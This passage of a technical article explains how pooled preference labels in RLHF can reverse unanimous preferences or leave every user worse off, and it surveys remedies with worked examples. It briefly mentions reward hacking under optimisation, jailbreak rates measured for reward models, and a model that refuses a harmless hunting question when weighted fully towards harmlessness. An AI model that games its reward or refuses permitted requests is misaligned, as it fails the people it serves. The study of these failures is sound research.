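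With fewer features, the advantage on unanimous pairs disappeared. When the researchers compressed the 768 features to 250, Bradley-Terry fitting reversed 6.29% of unanimous pairs and the new method 8.04%, although the new method still made fewer errors overall. The same happened with 150, 200 and 500 features. A likely reason is that the program penalizes a given shortfall equally whether the vote was five to nothing or three to two, while the Bradley-Terry loss counts every vote. A designer who cares mainly about unanimous preferences could give shortfalls on those pairs a heavier penalty.

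### Do large reward models avoid the problem?

The theorems prove that bad cases exist but don't show that they are common. In the six-output example, the reversed pair are near-copies, and choosing c instead of c′ lowers each voter's utility by at most 0.1, whereas utilities range over 5 for two of the voters. Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice. They study it because a reward that reverses a unanimous preference contradicts the clearest signal the data could contain.

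A small error in the reward can have a large effect on what the system writes. In the standard theory, training multiplies an output's original probability by exp(βr), up to a common factor, where r is the output's reward. The 
weaker the penalty for drifting from the original model, the larger β is. The reward for c is only 0.038 higher than for c′, but with β = 100, training would multiply the probability of c relative to c′ by about 44.

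Large reward models are also much more flexible than the linear ones in the theorem. Nasipuri and colleagues show that with d features, a linear reward can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 outputs, except when the features line up in a special way. It can also give those outputs any rewards, up to a constant, so Bradley-Terry fitting reduces to Borda count and respects unanimity. LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features would be enough for 4,097 outputs. Real datasets contain more outputs than that, but developers often train the features along with the weights, which adds far more freedom than the theorem allows.

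This is a good reason to doubt that a large model would reverse many unanimous pairs in its own training data, but it is weak evidence about new outputs. With F, G and H, the linear reward matched the best unrestricted rewards exactly and still put P above Q. Reinforcement learning searches for new outputs with high rewards, so errors on new outputs may matter more than errors on the training pairs. A more flexible model has more ways to fit the same comparisons, and fitting them doesn't ensure that it ranks new outputs as users would want.

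Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) describe another limit to flexibility in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They split the gap between a reward's loss and the lowest possible loss into two parts. Richer features reduce the part that comes from failing to distinguish outputs that people rate differently. But they can increase the part that comes from pooled preferences no single score can match, because they expose more of those preferences.

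Suppose answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each result implies a reward gap of 0.69, so the three gaps should add up to 2.08. But the gaps from A to B, B to C, and C back to A always add up to zero, whatever the rewards are. Features that treat two of the answers as identical hide this conflict, but the reward must then predict an even split between those two. In experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the best overall fit with an intermediate number of features.

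This trade-off concerns how closely a reward matches the votes, not whether it respects unanimous preferences. Borda count respects unanimous preferences even when majorities form cycles, so a poor fit caused by cycles need not reverse any of those preferences. Adding features cannot worsen a reward model's best possible fit, because the model could ignore them. The results with many features are presumably poorer because the best fit is harder to find.

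The best evidence on real people is still the deliberation data, where a linear reward on fixed features reversed 2.24% of unanimous pairs. Some of that unanimity may have been luck, since five people choosing at random would all agree on about 6% of pairs. None of these studies counts reversals by a large reward model trained in full. The Community Alignment dataset would allow such a test, because at least ten people judged the same answers to many of its prompts. Ten people choosing at random would all agree on only about 0.2% of pairs, so nearly every unanimous preference in it should be real. Researchers could withhold the unanimous pairs, train a reward model on the rest, and count how many of the withheld pairs it reverses.

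## How settling each question separately can leave everyone worse off

A reward can match every unanimous preference over individual answers and still produce a system that all its users would exchange for another. This can happen because a policy covers many questions, and users who disagree about the answer to each one may still agree about which of two policies is better.

### Three majorities that add up to a loss

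Suppose Ada, Ben and Cai's system receives casual, factual and personal requests equally often. For each kind of request, the system can add something to its answer or leave it out. The table shows how much each user values each addition, where leaving it out is worth 0.

| Addition | Ada | Ben | Cai |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joke in casual answers | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| A list of sources in factual answers | +1 | −3 | +1 |
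| A follow-up question in personal answers | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Two of the three users want each addition, so a developer who settles each question by majority vote will include all three additions. Yet every user would rather have none, because each gains 1 from each of two additions and loses 3 from the other.

Checking one answer at a time would not reveal the problem. At least one user prefers a joke and at least one prefers its absence, so neither is user-dominated. But the policy of always including the additions is user-dominated, because everyone prefers never including them. No policy is better for all three users than never including them, since every addition lowers their total utility by 1.

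The preference-cone test reveals the problem if we treat the three additions as attributes. Each user's weights add up to −1, so the entries of every nonzero vector in the cone add up to a negative number. A score that rewards all three additions equally has weights that add up to a positive number, so it is outside the cone.

Asking people to compare complete policies would also work. Bradley-Terry fitting with unrestricted rewards respects unanimous preferences, so it would rank "never" above "always". Three yes-or-no choices allow only eight policies, but thirty allow more than a billion. In practice, developers ask people about individual answers.

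### Answering as a random labeller would

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out how a trained model affects each person across all its answers. They consider questions with two possible answers and summarise the model by a vector called its impact:

impact = average over questions of α(p − 1/2).

Here α is the difference between the two answers' features, and p is the probability that the model gives the first answer. A user's welfare is the sum of the impact's entries, each multiplied by that user's weight on the corresponding feature. It measures how much better the model is for that user than flipping a coin on every question.

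In the example, each kind of request makes up a third of the total and involves one addition. A model that always includes the additions has p = 1, so each entry of its impact is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. Ada's weights are (1, 1, −3), so her welfare is −1/6. If the model never includes the additions, her welfare is +1/6. Ben and Cai have the same welfare as Ada in both cases.

A model's parameters affect welfare in a complicated way, but welfare is a weighted sum of the impact's entries. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat faces, which in the example is a cube with sides running from −1/6 to 1/6. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for every impact inside the shape, some setting of the model's parameters produces it, and that other settings get arbitrarily close to any impact on the surface. A designer can therefore choose the impact on users and then calculate the parameters that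 produce it.

They use this framework to analyse anonymous RLHF, the usual practice of pooling labels without tracking who gave them. Suppose questions occur in the same proportions in training as in use. At the best fit, the model's predicted choices match the labellers' on average, here for each feature instead of each answer. Those averages determine the impact, so the trained model gives every user the same welfare as a procedure that draws a random labeller for each question and answers as that person would.

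If Ada, Ben and Cai are the labellers and always pick the answer they prefer, a randomly chosen labeller picks the answer with a given addition two times in three. The fitted reward for each addition is therefore 0.69, which gives a probability of 2/3 under the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Policy | How often it includes the addition | Each user's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | +1/6 |
| Coin flip | 1/2 | 0 |
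| Anonymous RLHF | 2/3 | −1/18 |
| Always | 1 | −1/6 |

Everyone would be better off if the system chose its answers by coin flip instead of using its training. This result assumes that the model picks answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. Training that pushes harder towards high rewards would bring the model closer to always picking the answer with the higher reward, and could triple the loss.

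When every labeller is equally likely to be drawn for each question, the procedure gives the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship, which draws one person and follows that person's wishes on every question. If the draw picks Ada, her welfare is 5/6 and Ben's and Cai's are −1/2 each, so a user's expected welfare before the draw is (5/6 − 1/2 − 1/2)/3, which is again −1/18. After the draw, the winner has their ideal policy and would object to any change. A model that in effect draws again for each question has no such winner, and over many requests every user's welfare ends up close to −1/18.

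Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that random dictatorship is "strategyproof" and "unanimous", as is a wide family of rules that settle each question by its own vote. Unanimity applies only when everyone has identical preferences, in which case the system must do what they all want. It doesn't rule out the example, because Ada, Ben and Cai have different preferences and merely agree that "never" is better than "always".

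Strategyproof means that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, which makes the bad result hard to avoid here. If all three users voted against every addition, each would get 1/6. But any one of them could gain 2/9 by voting honestly, and each of the others would lose 2/9. When all three vote honestly, each gains 2/9 from their own vote and loses 2/9 from each of the other two votes, which takes them from 1/6 to −1/18.

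### When noisy choices show how much people care

A vote gives Cai's strong dislike of jokes no more weight than Ada's mild liking for them. But if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, they are less consistent when they care less, so their choices contain some information about how strong their preferences are.

With the values in the table as rewards, a user who values an addition at +1 picks it 73% of the time, and a user who values it at −3 picks it 5% of the time. The share of labels in favour is (0.731 + 0.731 + 0.047)/3, or about 0.503, so a slight majority of the pooled labels still wrongly favours the addition. If every value were half as large, the share would be 0.476, and most labels would correctly oppose it.

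| Size of the values | Labels in favour from a user who likes the addition | Labels in favour from the user who dislikes it | Pooled share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 62% | 18% | 47.6% |
| As in the example | 73% | 5% | 50.3% |
| Double | 88% | 0.2% | 58.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |

The difference comes from the shape of the logistic curve. The curve is almost straight near the middle, so a preference three times as strong moves the choice probability about three times as far from 50%, and pooled labels track the average value. Further out, the curve flattens. In the example, a value of +1 raises the probability by 23 percentage points and a value of −3 lowers it by 45, so two mild preferences outweigh an opposing one that is three times as strong.

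Training that pushes towards higher rewards can turn a small lean in the labels into a large effect on welfare. With the halved values, a model that copies the share of 0.476 gives each user a welfare of only 0.004, but this training would raise that welfare towards 1/12. With the original values and a share of 0.503, the same training would lower everyone's welfare towards −1/6. However, a model that copies the labels exactly also copies their noise. If all three users valued an addition at +1, the model would still leave it out 27% of the time.

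People can also distort this information by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that with noisy labels, each labeller gains by choosing more decisively than their true preferences imply, and always gains more by exaggerating further. If everyone did this in the example, the labels would become plain votes again and everyone's welfare would return to −1/18.

A more basic objection is that how consistently people choose one answer over another may not measure how much they care about the difference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake in an answer with removing dangerous medical advice from it. People would choose the improved answer nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Noise in people's choices may show how hard a difference is to notice,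 and an easily noticed difference, such as a spelling correction, can matter little.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

A policy that maximizes average utility can't be user-dominated. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far pooled training can fall short of that maximum. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. The paper puts every user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses a number β for how reliably people pick the answer they like better.

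On this scale, a joke is worth 1/3 to Ada, 1/3 to Ben and 0 to Cai, and leaving it out is worth 0, 0 and 1. With β = 3, the choice probabilities are the same as before, so 50.3% of labels favour the joke. A method that follows this narrow majority gets an average utility of 2/9, while leaving the joke out would give 1/3, which is 1.5 times as much. The same thing happens with the sources and the follow-up questions. A different person loses out each time, so the lower average utility on each question leaves every user worse off over the three.

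Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This ratio is 1.08 when β is 1, 1.66 when β is 3 and 5.00 when β is 10. When β is 10, even the best method may achieve only a fifth of the possible average utility, however many users give feedback.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give a short version of the proof in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, using two straight lines that bound the logistic curve. Suppose a user's utilities for two answers differ by d. The chance of picking the better one exceeds 50% by at most βd/4, because the curve is steepest in the middle. It also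 exceeds 50% by at least d times the excess for the largest possible gap, because the curve flattens as the gap grows. The formula above is the ratio of the two slopes. This ratio is the most by which comparisons can undervalue a strong preference relative to a weak one, so it also limits how far a mixture can fall short of the best mixture if it wins at least half of their comparisons.

RLHF does worse in the same analysis. The table shows how distortion grows when β is large and comparisons are unlimited. The last column applies when the model must stay within some distance of the original model, as in most practical training.

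| Method | Free to give any answer | Kept close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per user | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | Between about β and a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β, or unlimited |

The unlimited case can arise when data collection favours particular pairs of answers instead of drawing the two answers independently. The bounds for RLHF also apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

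When the model is free to give any answer, none of these limits grows with the number of possible answers. The limits in classical voting theory are worse because it assumes that people always pick the option they prefer. Votes then contain no information about how strong preferences are, and distortion can grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, even for voting rules that use chance.

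In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues dispute the pessimistic view of RLHF. They study a version that clips the learned rewards, and trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model tends to write. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities in these two sets. If no answer is more than ten times as common in one set as in the other, B is about 2.3. In a representative range of penalties for drifting from the original model, distortion grows roughly in proportion to βB. Without a mismatch, it grows no faster than β, which is the best possible rate apart from a constant factor. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down.

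The two papers are compatible, since one describes the worst case over all datasets and the other identifies which datasets cause it. Developers can reduce the mismatch by having people compare answers from the model they are about to train. But answers drawn from a model in the ordinary way are often too alike to reveal some preferences, as Zhang and colleagues found when they built the Community Alignment dataset.

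Low distortion also doesn't rule out unanimous rejection. Suppose the original model adds a joke half the time and people compare the two answers equally often, so there is no mismatch. If nothing limits how far the model can move, RLHF and Nash learning both end up always adding the joke, which loses a third of the possible average utility. Doing the same for the other two questions produces the policy that everyone rejects. Its distortion is 1.5, which is below 1.66 and therefore consistent with all the bounds.

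The worst case assumes very mixed preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the loss for a group nearly disappears if almost all its members share a favourite answer that the model is free to give. Their method learns one policy that can vary its answers according to a user's groups, which may overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mixture. The method requires each user's group memberships both in training and in use.

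### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

More data would not fix the labels about jokes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that when users' preferences differ, no method can always learn from anonymous comparisons which answer has the higher average reward.

We can see why with a second population in which everyone values the joke at +0.013. Each person then picks it 50.3% of the time, which matches the average for Ada, Ben and Cai. If each label comes from a new, unidentified person, the two datasets look the same however large they are. But the joke is a slight improvement for everyone in the second population, while its average value in the first is −1/3, so any method that judges the joke correctly for one population must misjudge it for the other.

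Shirali and colleagues give an example about summaries with the same numbers. One type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Compared with a short summary, a medium one is worth 1 more to two types and 3 less to the other. RLHF and DPO therefore favour medium summaries, although short and long ones both have higher average rewards. This result is not user-dominated, because the third type prefers medium summaries. It would be user-dominated only if the users' roles changed from task to task, as in the three-choice example.

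Recording which labels come from the same person provides some of the missing information. If Ada, Ben and Cai each judged the joke twice, with the second choice independent of the first, they would choose it both times in 35.7% of cases on average. In the population where everyone is nearly indifferent, the figure would be 25.3%. The gap shows that people differ. Shirali and colleagues use such linked labels to estimate the variance in users' rewards, which also cannot be learned from anonymous data, and then correct DPO for that variance.

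The correction uses the approximation

pooled share ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V,

where σ is the logistic curve, σ″ is its second derivative, m is the average reward difference and V is its variance. For the joke, m is −1/3 and V is 3.56. If everyone had the average value, 41.7% of labels would favour the joke. The second term adds 7.1 points, which is most of the distance to the true 50.3%. The correction is therefore useful but incomplete when people differ this much.

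If people follow the Bradley-Terry formula, labels from every type of user on every question are enough to learn the average exactly. One way is to keep only the cases in which all the labels agree. Because the labels are noisy, Ada, Ben and Cai would all favour the joke 2.5% of the time and all oppose it 6.9% of the time. The logarithm of 2.5/6.9 is −1, which is the sum of their values. So when they agree, they usually agree on the answer with the higher total utility. However, this method discards nine out of ten sets of labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, when there are more than three types of user, a broad class of methods that train the model directly on the labels cannot avoid this waste.

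They tested this approach by simulating users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on labels the users agreed on. To get such a label for every pair, they redrew labels until the simulated users agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

### Asking again, or asking how much

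In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) show that we can rank options by average utility if each person repeats the same comparison enough times. The number of repetitions needed grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility we want to detect. They prove that no method can work with fewer repetitions, apart from a constant factor.

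One of their methods turns each person's choices into a score. If a person picks an option in W out of d comparisons, the score is H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. With three comparisons, an option scores about 1.83 for three wins, 0.5 for two, −0.5 for one and −1.83 for none. The expected score quickly approaches the person's true value as d grows.

For the joke, the average expected score over the three users is +0.006 with one comparison each and +0.010 with two. With three it is −0.004, which has the right sign but is still far from the true average of −0.33. Detecting such a small number would take many people.

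The method requires a person's repeated choices to be independent, but someone who has just judged a pair will probably remember their earlier choice. Repeated choices are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao point out that by January 2024 a large public collection of chatbot votes had 240,000 from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each, spread over different questions.

Asking people how much they care about each question may be simpler than inferring it from their choices. Whitfill and Slocum prove that even for one person, choices between answers can't always show which model that person prefers. Suppose two models differ on two questions, and each is better on one. A person who cares more about the first question and a person who cares more about the second would make the same choices between answers but prefer different models. They assume that choices are free of noise.

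Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. In one experiment, labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated payments favoured the model they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO on ordinary choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on payments was correct 92% of the time and DPO 33%, with ties counted as correct for both.

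This is one of the few experiments that compare judgments of individual answers with judgments of a whole policy. In a larger training run, both methods gave the preferred answer about equally often. Weighting the answers by stated payments put the new method ahead, 56.7% to 52.8%, though it did worse on questions of style.

If Ada, Ben and Cai's payments matched their values, the payments for each addition would add up to −1, and the system would leave out every addition. But richer people can offer more for the same benefit. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's payments by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of differences in wealth but also treats someone who cares deeply about AI answers like someone who hardly cares. Their labellers also never had to pay the amounts they offered.

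### Four sets of human choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's weights from real choices in four areas: which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food, whom to save in trolley problems, and which AI answer is better. The choices between AI answers came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset who had each made at least 20 choices. The researchers described these answers by 15 features.

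For each area, they calculated how much lower average welfare is under a random dictatorship than under the policy that maximises it. They also calculated the average majority margin, the gap between the shares of people who favour each option. A margin of 0.60 means a typical split of 80 to 20. The last row gives the same figures for the three-choice example.

| Choices | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
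|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| AI answers | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |
| Three-choice example | 0.33 | 133% |

Anonymous RLHF would lose the same amounts if labellers always picked the answer they preferred and each contributed equally to every question. In theory the loss can be far larger, because the result of a random dictatorship does not depend on how strongly a minority objects. But in the real choices, a majority with a weak preference rarely opposed a minority with a very strong one, and people often disagreed only about how much a feature mattered.

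A loss below 100% means that people were better off on average than with coin flips, so none of the four areas reproduces the example, in which everyone was worse off. But among the 2,387 annotators, anonymous RLHF, random dictatorship and even the policy with the highest average welfare each left some people worse off than coin flips would have. The study did not report whether another policy would have suited every annotator better than anonymous RLHF.

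The estimated weights are more reliable in some areas than in others. They correctly predicted 88% of people's other choices about kidneys and 75% of those about AI answers, but only 60% in a sample of people who judged trolley problems. In that sample, the predicted probabilities fitted people's choices worse than assigning 50% to every option. Errors in the weights can make people seem to disagree more than they do, so the 41.8% loss may be an overestimate.

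### What welfare floors cost

A designer who knows people's weights can set a welfare floor, a minimum welfare for each person, and then maximise average welfare subject to it. A floor of zero means that nobody does worse than with coin flips. That floor would rule out the RLHF policy in the three-choice example, which gives everyone a welfare of −1/18.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the result always maximises some weighted sum of utilities. Anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor gets extra weight, and nobody's weight decreases. The score therefore stays inside the preference cone, and no other policy can be better for everyone.

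Among the Community Alignment annotators, floors removed the worst losses, but average welfare fell as the floor rose towards zero. A few people caused most of this drop. Their tastes differed so much from the others' that meeting their minimum changed the policy for everyone, and removing any one of them from the data would have made the rest better off. However, the study's estimates of how one person's presence affects another are imprecise. Estimates calculated from separate halves of each annotator's choices had a correlation of only 0.39.

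Another option is to guarantee each person at least the welfare they would get from a random dictatorship. The designer then picks the policy with the highest average welfare among those that meet this guarantee. In the three-choice example, that policy is "never", which gives everyone 1/6. This method repairs the kind of loss that pooled labels can cause, but it requires an estimate of each person's weights, which anonymous labels cannot provide.

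## Rewards that keep attributes or users apart

Welfare floors, Leximax Copeland and the slack program can all improve on ordinary pooled training, but each still leads to one score for everybody. Other designs keep more detail by scoring each attribute separately or learning different rewards for different users.

### Several attributes with fixed weights

The smallest change to a single-metric reward is to measure more attributes and add up the scores. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model with two outputs based on the same features of the answer. One output is an ordinary reward fitted to people's comparisons. The other predicts scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The designer can then use the ordinary reward, the average of the attribute scores, or a combination of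 the two.

The researchers optimised a small language model against several rewards, using prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data, and judged the results with a larger reward model. Correcting only for length did not prevent reward hacking. The answers got slightly better when the researchers picked the best of many drafts, but worse under reinforcement learning. The two-output model beat all the alternatives in both tests.

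Adding attribute scores to an ordinary reward can also give worse results than the ordinary reward alone. This happened when the researchers trained the attribute model separately and used the combined reward to pick the best draft. They blame the attribute model's poor accuracy, since detailed scores are much scarcer than comparisons. In the two-output model, the ordinary reward did about as well by itself as in combination, so the benefit seems to come mostly from the features the two outputs share, and less from adding the scores.

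A sum with fixed weights can include an omitted attribute, but it still has to pass the exchange-rate test. For Ada, Ben and Cai, the plain sum t + b passes with a rate of 1, but this depends on the units. If the designer scored thoroughness from 0 to 100 and brevity from 0 to 10, the plain sum would in effect be 10t + b, and P would beat Q by 100 to 85. A plain average also gives every attribute a positive weight, which is wrong for any attribute that users want less of, possibly including verbosity.

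### Weights that users set themselves

Any fixed weights also favour either Ada or Cai. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by setting the weights only after training. The method starts from one pretrained model and trains a separate copy on each reward. If a user wants 70% of the weight on the first reward and 30% on the second, it averages the two copies' parameters, the internal numbers that determine how a network behaves, in the same proportions. The resulting single network takes no more compute to run than either copy.

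Averaging two networks does not always produce a useful one. It fails for networks trained from scratch, but it seems to work here because copies of the same pretrained model stay close to each other during training. Rame and colleagues prove that the mixtures are nearly optimal in a simplified setting, and otherwise rely on experiments.

In one experiment, a language model summarised news stories, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The researchers compared the mixtures with models trained separately for each set of weights. They scored each method by the area between its best trade-offs and an ideal point, so smaller is better. The mixtures scored 0.367 and the separate models 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, the mixtures scored 1.176 and the separate models 1.186. The mixtures were therefore about as good, but needed only two training runs.

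In a test with image generators, training on a single reward produced a dominated system. The researchers trained two copies of a generator, each on a different model of aesthetic taste. A mixture with 10% or 20% of the second copy scored higher than the first copy on both rewards, including the one the first copy was trained to maximise. Anyone who valued a positive weighted sum of the two rewards would have done better with the mixture, on average.

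Parameter averaging never trains a model on the intermediate trade-offs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes MAESTRO, a method that does. It writes the weight of each attribute into the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and rewards the answer with the corresponding weighted sum. It draws the weights at random during training, gradually favoring those on which the model currently does worst. The table compares the two methods on a public set of risky questions. Here, area means the area that the trade-offs cover, so larger is better.

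| Measure | Rewarded soups | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness: area covered | 8.79 | 10.59 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness: reward at the worst-served weights | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Humour and helpfulness: area covered | 5.54 | 8.87 |
| Humour and helpfulness: reward at the worst-served weights | 0.35 | 1.08 |
| GPU hours for harmlessness and helpfulness | 18.5 | 9.0 |

Training a separate model for each of eleven sets of weights took 102 GPU hours. MAESTRO still scored higher on harmlessness and helpfulness when the researchers scored the same answers with reward models not used in training. On a summarising task, however, it did no better than rewarded soups at the weights with the worst results. The two rewards in that task were nearly unrelated, and many settings gave results that another setting beat on both rewards.

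One prompt was a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun. The model listed animals when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice to check local laws when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues note that when an attribute has zero weight, the model can miss a chance to improve it without making the others worse. The refusal may be an example, if a reply about hunting laws would have been just as harmless.

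Adjustable weights can give both Ada and Cai the answers they want, but only if they choose the right weights. Ada gets Q if she puts 67% of the weight on thoroughness, and Cai gets R if he puts 33% on it. If Ada puts 75% on thoroughness instead, P beats Q by 7.5 to 7.25 and she gets an answer she likes less.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also puts the user's numbers in the prompt, but treats them partly as targets. Training maximises the weighted sum minus a penalty that applies when the average rewards are too far from the numbers requested. In a toy task where agents could catch fish or gather wood, those trained on ordinary weighted sums mostly specialised in one of the two, while the new method produced mixtures close to those requested. This could help a user who wants a compromise that no weighted sum selects, like answer V at (6.4, 6.4). However, the penalty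 treats exceeding a target as an error. For a request of (0.7, 0.3), rewards of (0.9, 0.5) miss by as much as rewards of (0.5, 0.1), although the first pair is better on both attributes. The penalty alone could therefore favour an attribute-dominated answer, and only the weighted sum counteracts this.

### Separate rewards for users or groups

A designer can learn several rewards from users' comparisons instead of asking users for weights. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) does this without knowing who belongs to which group. The method starts with many random reward functions and puts the comparisons in a random order. It goes through the comparisons one at a time, removing every function that ranks the two answers wrongly, until one function is left. If all the remaining functions get a comparison wrong, they all stay.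 The method repeats this with new random orders to fill a pool with the selected functions, then makes small random changes to the pool and starts again.

Suppose the first comparison is Ada's choice of P over R. Among reward functions with positive weights, only those that weight thoroughness much more heavily than brevity remain. Cai's choice of R over Q is then ignored, because no remaining function is consistent with it. If Cai's choice came first, the final reward might be like his instead. A single pooled reward would have to compromise between Ada and Cai.

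The researchers tested this on comparisons that some annotators had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no labels showing which criterion was used. They measured how often each reward failed on jailbreaks, prompts that set the two goals against each other.

| Reward | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
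| One reward for all the data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average of the learned set | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| Low score from the learned set | 15.0% | 65.7% |

The last row uses the score at the 10th percentile of the set, so an answer does well only if nearly all the rewards score it highly. The set reduced jailbreaks but slightly lowered helpfulness. An earlier method that predicts a range of scores for each answer did slightly better when used in the same cautious way, at 13.4% for jailbreaks and 66.2% for helpfulness.

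Another difficulty is that small groups supply little data. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) start with a reward model that takes each user's identity and past choices into account. They train it on everyone's data, which suits the majority, and then train it further on each minority group's comparisons to produce a specialist for that group. Finally, they train a single model to match the reward gap that the specialist for the user's group predicts for each comparison. The method needs group labels only during training.

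The table shows how often several models predicted users' choices correctly on two datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP. The minority in Personal-LLM is the 15% of users with the least common preferences, and in DSP it is three groups of 5% each.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
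| Personalised | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised, then trained on a minority | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On DSP, the shared reward predicted minority choices less well than guessing, presumably because minorities often want the opposite of what the majority wants. Training on a minority alone reversed the problem. PAFO improved on the personalised model for both groups in both datasets. But on Personal-LLM, two other personalised methods predicted minority choices less well than the shared reward, at 50.3% and 34.0%.

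Zhao and colleagues aim for what they call Pareto fairness, where no group's predictions can improve without another's getting worse. The system still has to act on those predictions. Giving each user the answer that scores highest under their own reward fixes the failure caused by pooling, but averaging the rewards to choose one answer for everybody again raises the question of how to weight them.

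Results can be much better on constructed groups than on real people. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. Sorting the raters into three clusters and fitting a separate reward to each cluster raised accuracy from 46.9% with a shared reward to 67.9%, and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But the shared reward was easy to beat because it did worse than guessing. The paper attributes the gap to a majority dominating minorities, which is hard to reconcile with its three equal groups of 20 raters.

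In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) clustered 21 real people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. A single reward shared by everyone predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and the rewards for two clusters predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three are close to guessing, so the models may have been too weak to show much about how people differ.

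### Maximising the reward of the worst-off

A designer who has a reward for each group can train a single system to maximize the lowest of those rewards. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) introduced this max-min training for language models. In a small experiment where one group wanted positive text and another wanted concise text, the trained model satisfied both.

Max-min selects the answer whose lowest utility among users is highest. If every user prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer also has the higher lowest utility, so max-min never selects a user-dominated answer. For Ada, Ben and Cai, the lowest utility is 10 for P and S and 13 for Q and R, so max-min selects either Q or R.

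Unlike unanimity, max-min depends on how we scale people's utilities. If Dana joins the group with weights (1, 0), the lowest utility becomes 10 for P, 8 for Q, 5 for R and 0 for S. Max-min then selects P, although the other three users prefer Q. Doubling Dana's weights doesn't change her preferences, but the lowest utility becomes 13 for Q and stays at 10 for P, so max-min selects Q.

Max-min can also fail strong Pareto when there is a tie. Suppose the system cannot produce P but can produce L, a longer version of Q that is no more thorough. With Dana's original weights, the utilities are as follows.

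| Answer | Thoroughness | Brevity | Ada | Ben | Cai | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 8 | 5 | 21 | 13 | 18 | 8 |
| L | 8 | 2 | 18 | 10 | 12 | 8 |

Dana is the worst-off in both rows and gets 8 either way, so max-min ranks Q and L equally and may select L, even though Q is better for the other three. Leximin fixes this by breaking ties with the second-lowest utility, then the third-lowest, and so on. It selects Q because Q's second-lowest utility is 13 and L's is 10.

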